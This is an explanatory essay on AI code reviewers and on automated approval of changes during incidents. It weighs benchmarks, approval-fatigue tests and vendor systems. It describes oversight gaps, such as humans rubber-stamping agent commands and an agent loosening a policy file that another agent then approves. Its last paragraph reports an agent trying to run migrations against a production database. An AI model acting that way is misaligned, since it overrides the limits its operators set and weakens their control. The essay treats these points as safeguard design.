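Requiring a person to merge every change assumes that the person has time to read it. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes with a human review fell to 68% as output doubled. Bristowe, in *Code review is theater now*, argues that no reviewer can catch every bug at this pace, and that automatic checks in the deployment pipeline should determine what is fit to ship. Octopus Deploy, where Bristowe works, sells deployment software and would benefit from this approach.

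Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the best evidence that approval can become a formality. It describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused just six that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have blocked 943. Refusals fell from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

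Reviewing a pull request differs from what the testers did, though. They weren't working on their own projects, and they answered one request after another, whereas an engineer on call may see one or two fixes in a night. In ordinary use, Anthropic's customers approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People seem to think harder when a decision is bigger and comes less often. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

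Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* makes a weaker argument. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, points out that people had reviewed and approved all the product changes that caused its past outages. But at a company where people approve every change, they would have approved the ones that caused outages however well they reviewed them.

### What AI reviewers catch

CRBugBench, a benchmark from October 2026, tests AI reviewers on real bugs. Its public part, which *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* describes, contains 1,000 review tasks built from past pull requests in 98 open-source projects. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer spotted the bug before the merge. In the other half, people noticed it only afterwards, so the researchers had to trace it back to the change that caused it:

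1. They collected merged pull requests that fixed a bug and closed an issue describing it.
2. They took the lines that each fix had changed or deleted and looked up which commits had last touched them.
3. They picked the earlier pull request that accounted for most of those lines.
4. An AI model checked whether that pull request had really introduced the bug or had only tidied the code around it.

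The fourth step discarded 432 of 1,168 matches. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues traced bugs in much the same way, which may have added to their false matches. CRBugBench reports that 37 of 40 finished tasks were judged valid on manual inspection.

Each AI reviewer received the code as it was before the change, the diff, and the pull request's title and description. Nobody told it there was a bug. It listed its comments in order of severity, and three other models judged whether any comment described the known bug. The best reviewer was Claude Opus 5, running in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool.

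| When people found the bug | In the first comment | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merge | 48.3% | 79.6% | 86.0% |
| After the merge | 36.2% | 64.2% | 68.6% |

Across both groups, Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments. Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, had found 47.7%.

The second row matters more to a team worried about bugs reaching production. Those bugs got past whatever review the projects already had, so they show what an AI reviewer could add. A reviewer that caught only the bugs colleagues already catch would save time but wouldn't make production safer.

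Neither row compares the AI with people. The groups were defined so that people had found every bug in the first before the merge and none in the second. The paper's figure of 50% for bugs caught by humans alone therefore reflects only the equal size of the groups. With 900 early bugs and 100 late ones, it would have been 90%. The figure of 82.1% for people and AI together also depends on the group sizes, because it is the average of 100% and 64.2%. The selection steps also didn't require that anyone had reviewed the changes in the second group, so some bugs may have escaped because nobody looked.

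The benchmark also can't show how often an AI reviewer would reject a good change, because every task contains a bug. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review, and a program that approves changes has to turn those comments into a yes or no. If it blocked a change only when the first comment was serious, it would stop at most 36.2% of the late bugs. If it blocked a change whenever there was any comment, it would probably block many good fixes too.

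AI review also takes time. Opus 5 took an average of 11.1 minutes on the late bugs, but in the earlier outage example a review was worth the delay only if it took no more than nine minutes. A four-line diff should be quicker to review than the benchmark's typical change of 189 lines.

### Which bugs they miss

AI reviewers did worse on changes that were large or mixed several file types. They were more likely to miss minor bugs and usability problems. Two other weaknesses are more worrying for incident response.

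After adjusting for size and other differences, the AI's odds of finding a bug were about half as high in pull requests that fixed bugs as in those that added features. The researchers suspect that the AI mainly checks whether the fix is plausible and looks less for new problems.

The other concerns bugs that the diff doesn't reveal. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff as when finding it took knowledge of the project, a search through other files or a test run. This may partly explain why performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from a large company's private code. Only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. The researchers estimate that this difference explains about a fifth of the drop. Some of the rest may come from the models' familiarity with well-known public projects.

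Six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of their runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched the code and rarely ran it. Some also trusted the pull request's author too much. In a task from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what it was supposed to do.

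The checkout-svc pull request has several of these features. It is a fix, the evidence of a leak is outside the diff, and the description states a cause with confidence. Only its small size would help an AI reviewer.

### Do author and reviewer share blind spots?

If two reviewers each miss 40% of faults independently, together they miss 16%. If they miss the same faults, the second catches nothing new. An AI reviewer could similarly miss an AI author's mistakes, because both may lack the knowledge needed to recognize them.

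Zietsman (2026) tested AI reviewers on short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found five textbook errors in every run. It did less well when the bug broke a professional convention that the code didn't mention, and it missed an incorrect method of estimating interest rates in all five attempts. Zietsman then gave four AI tools five more functions of this kind and ran each test five times.

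| Planted bug | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the gas trading day | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Ship identification numbers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

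In the aviation case, Claude's output firmly presented the wrong values as the official ones. Gemini's success there shows that a second model can help, but no tool found the medical error.

Zietsman expects models from the same family to share errors, but the table only weakly supports this. Claude and Codex had identical results despite coming from rival companies, and Amazon Q did much worse than Claude even though it runs on an Anthropic model. The tools seem to have failed mainly when they lacked the rule, and a human reviewer who didn't know it would probably fail too. The experiments are also very small and used planted bugs, so they can't show whether a model overlooks its own natural mistakes more often than another model's.

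CRBugBench gives some evidence on mixing models. A single review found 49.0% of the late bugs. When one model combined three reviews, it found 53.6% if they came from copies of the same model and 52.8% if they came from three different models. Combining reviews therefore helped a little, but using different models added no further benefit. People must have written many of the faulty changes, since the oldest date from 2015. If AI reviewers are weaker on AI authors' mistakes, 64.2% is too optimistic for agent-written fixes.

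A team may therefore gain more by giving the reviewer new information than by choosing a different model. An AI reviewer that sees only the checkout-svc diff and the agent's explanation is unlikely to notice a leak, whichever model it uses. One that also sees a month of memory readings and the previous version's behaviour could test the diagnosis.

### Intercom's figures

Intercom's review program gives parts of each review to separate agents. For example, one checks whether the diff matches its description, and another looks for errors in logic. The program won't approve a change that is too large, complex or broad, and the author must break it down. It approved 19.2% of all pull requests without a human reviewer. Engineers can always ask for a human review, and whoever ships a change has to watch it go live and be ready to roll it back.

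Intercom reports several favourable results, but none of them compares software approval with human approval of similar changes.

| Result | What Intercom compared |
|---|---|
| No reverts | Nothing; this was a pilot of just over 100 software-approved changes |
| 0.53% of back-end changes reverted, against 5.39% | AI-written code and human-written code |
| 0.22% of front-end changes reverted, against 2.00% | AI-written code and human-written code |
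| 35% less downtime from faulty changes | The company before and after a nine-month productivity drive |

The revert rates are better evidence about who wrote the changes than about who approved them. Agents did most of the work on over 93% of Intercom's pull requests. If this figure and the 19.2% cover the same period, the software approved only about a fifth of the agents' pull requests, and the low revert rate mostly reflects changes that people approved.

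The pilot was too small to reveal much. If 0.53% of changes normally get reverted, a sample of 100 changes would have no reverts 59% of the time.

Deployments doubled while downtime fell, so downtime per deployment dropped by about two-thirds. Smaller changes or better authors could have caused this improvement.

Even a direct comparison of reverts would favour the software, because it approves only the easier changes. Suppose a team has 500 small changes, 2% of them faulty, and 500 large ones, 10% of them faulty. A program approves 200 of the small changes without checking them. People review the other 800, stop half of the faulty ones and approve the rest.

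| Approver | Changes merged | Faulty changes merged | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The useless program | 200 | 4 | 2.0% |
| People | 772 | 28 | 3.6% |

The program looks almost twice as good as the people, although it did nothing. For a fair test, the team would randomly assign each change that qualifies for software approval to the program or to a person.

### Who approves and who merges

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that can approve or block merge requests, GitLab's term for pull requests. Up to seven specialised agents look for problems, and a coordinator weighs their findings. The coordinator approves a change with a few warnings if production isn't at risk, withdraws its approval if the warnings suggest a pattern, and blocks the merge if it finds anything critical. The system doesn't merge changes itself. Cloudflare says it doesn't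 replace human review and warns that it struggles with timing bugs and effects on other systems.

A human can override Cloudflare's AI reviewer by commenting "break glass", which forces an approval. Engineers did this on 288 of 48,095 merge requests in the first month. Cloudflare gives an urgent fix as a typical reason, so incident fixes may be among the changes most likely to skip the AI's verdict. Skipping it may often be unnecessary, since half of the reviews finish in under 3 minutes and 39 seconds.

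By August, the reviewer had flagged nearly 230,000 departures from Cloudflare's engineering standards. Reimann reports in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that it withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them. Cloudflare wants agents to propose more fixes and engineers to remain responsible for approving them.

Anthropic has moved further. When it launched its Code Review product in March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said that approval was "still a human call". In November it launched Claude Ship, which adds an agent that can approve changes. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) sets out what each part does:

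| Part of Claude Ship | What it does | Can it approve? | Can it merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Review | Comments on the change | No | No |
| PR Steward | Pushes fixes for failed checks, conflicts and review comments | No | No |
| Claude Approvals | Applies the team's written policy | Yes, where the policy allows | No, but its approval can trigger auto-merge |

Citing the documentation, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that a change can reach the main code without a person touching it if the team has enabled GitHub's auto-merge and written a suitable policy. Otherwise, someone with the right permission has to merge it.

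The policy is a file in the repository, so the team should require human approval for any change to it. Otherwise one agent could propose looser rules and another could approve them. PR Steward also pushes its own commits, so the team should dismiss earlier approvals when the code changes. GitHub does this automatically for approvals by its own Copilot reviewer.

Between June and September, Anthropic's Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests and cut the share it later reverted by over 40%. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more pull requests than before. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the company's caveat that Claude's review on that team is "one layer of a broader process".

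Anthropic advises most customers to start in observe-only mode, in which the software records its decisions but doesn't enforce them. This also lets a team collect evidence with little effort, by comparing the software's decisions with those of its engineers and later with what went wrong.

### Incident agents that act without approval

Some incident tools can skip the pull request. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates alerts and can change the cloud resources behind a service. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two settings. In Review mode, the agent proposes each infrastructure change, and an administrator clicks "Approve" or "Deny". In Autonomous mode, the agent makes the change and reports it afterwards.

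Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, and new agents start in it. But an incident response plan, which specifies the incidents an agent handles, has its own setting that defaults to Autonomous. If a team accepts the defaults, its agent could therefore change production without asking for approval, provided it has the necessary permissions. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, including those that resize machines or grant access rights. It could raise a memory limit directly, with no diff for anyone to read.

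Microsoft suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switching to Autonomous mode for the kinds the team always approves. This is a poor test by itself, because a team that clicks "Approve" out of habit would pass it, and a few weeks may include only a handful of real incidents. A better test would be whether the approved actions ended the incidents without causing new ones.

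### Three changes, sorted by risk

Most of these systems let software approve low-risk changes and send the rest to people. A team can judge the risk by how easily it can undo the change, how many users and services the change reaches, how large it is, and whether tests would expose a mistake. Here is how three changes that might follow an alert compare:

| | Rollback to the last version | Higher memory limit | Migration that deletes a database column |
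|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing it | Usually easy | Easy | Requires a backup, and may lose recent data |
| Reach | One service | One service and the machines it runs on | Every program that uses the column |
| Size | Possibly many lines | Four lines | Often one line |
| Tests | The old version has already run in production | Unlikely to reveal a leak | May not show what real data would be lost |
| Who could approve it | Software, under conditions | Software, within limits | A person |

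Size is the easiest of these criteria to measure but the most misleading. Cloudflare's system sends changes of up to ten lines to a single general reviewer and a cheaper coordinator, unless they touch security-related files. The memory-limit change would get this light review, and a one-line migration might too. Categories can also be ambiguous. cubic's *Auto-approval*, which describes a commercial review tool, lists small configuration edits as suitable for software approval and infrastructure changes as needing a person's approval, and the memory-limit change fits both categories.

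Software can reasonably approve a rollback if the old version was healthy and few other changes have gone in since. It should also check that nobody has migrated the database in the meantime, because the old code may not work with the new structure. If any of these checks fails, an engineer should decide.

Whether software should approve the higher memory limit is harder to decide. Software can't verify the diagnosis, but it can check that the new limit is below a ceiling the team has chosen and that the machines have room. Across the 20 copies of checkout-svc, the new request would reserve an extra 2.5GiB in total, and the new limit would allow up to 7.5GiB more use. If both checks pass, automatic approval could restore sales quickly at little risk. The program should then ask an engineer to look for a memory leak in the morning, as a careful reviewer would.

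A person should approve any migration that deletes data, even during an outage. A careful team would also have the engineer confirm that a recent backup exists and that no running program still needs the data. Adding an empty column is usually much safer, so the approval policy should depend on what the migration does.

Rules about pull requests don't stop an agent from running a migration directly. One entry in Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour describes an attempt to run migrations against a production database. To prevent this, a team has to give the agent database credentials that don't allow it to change the schema or delete data.
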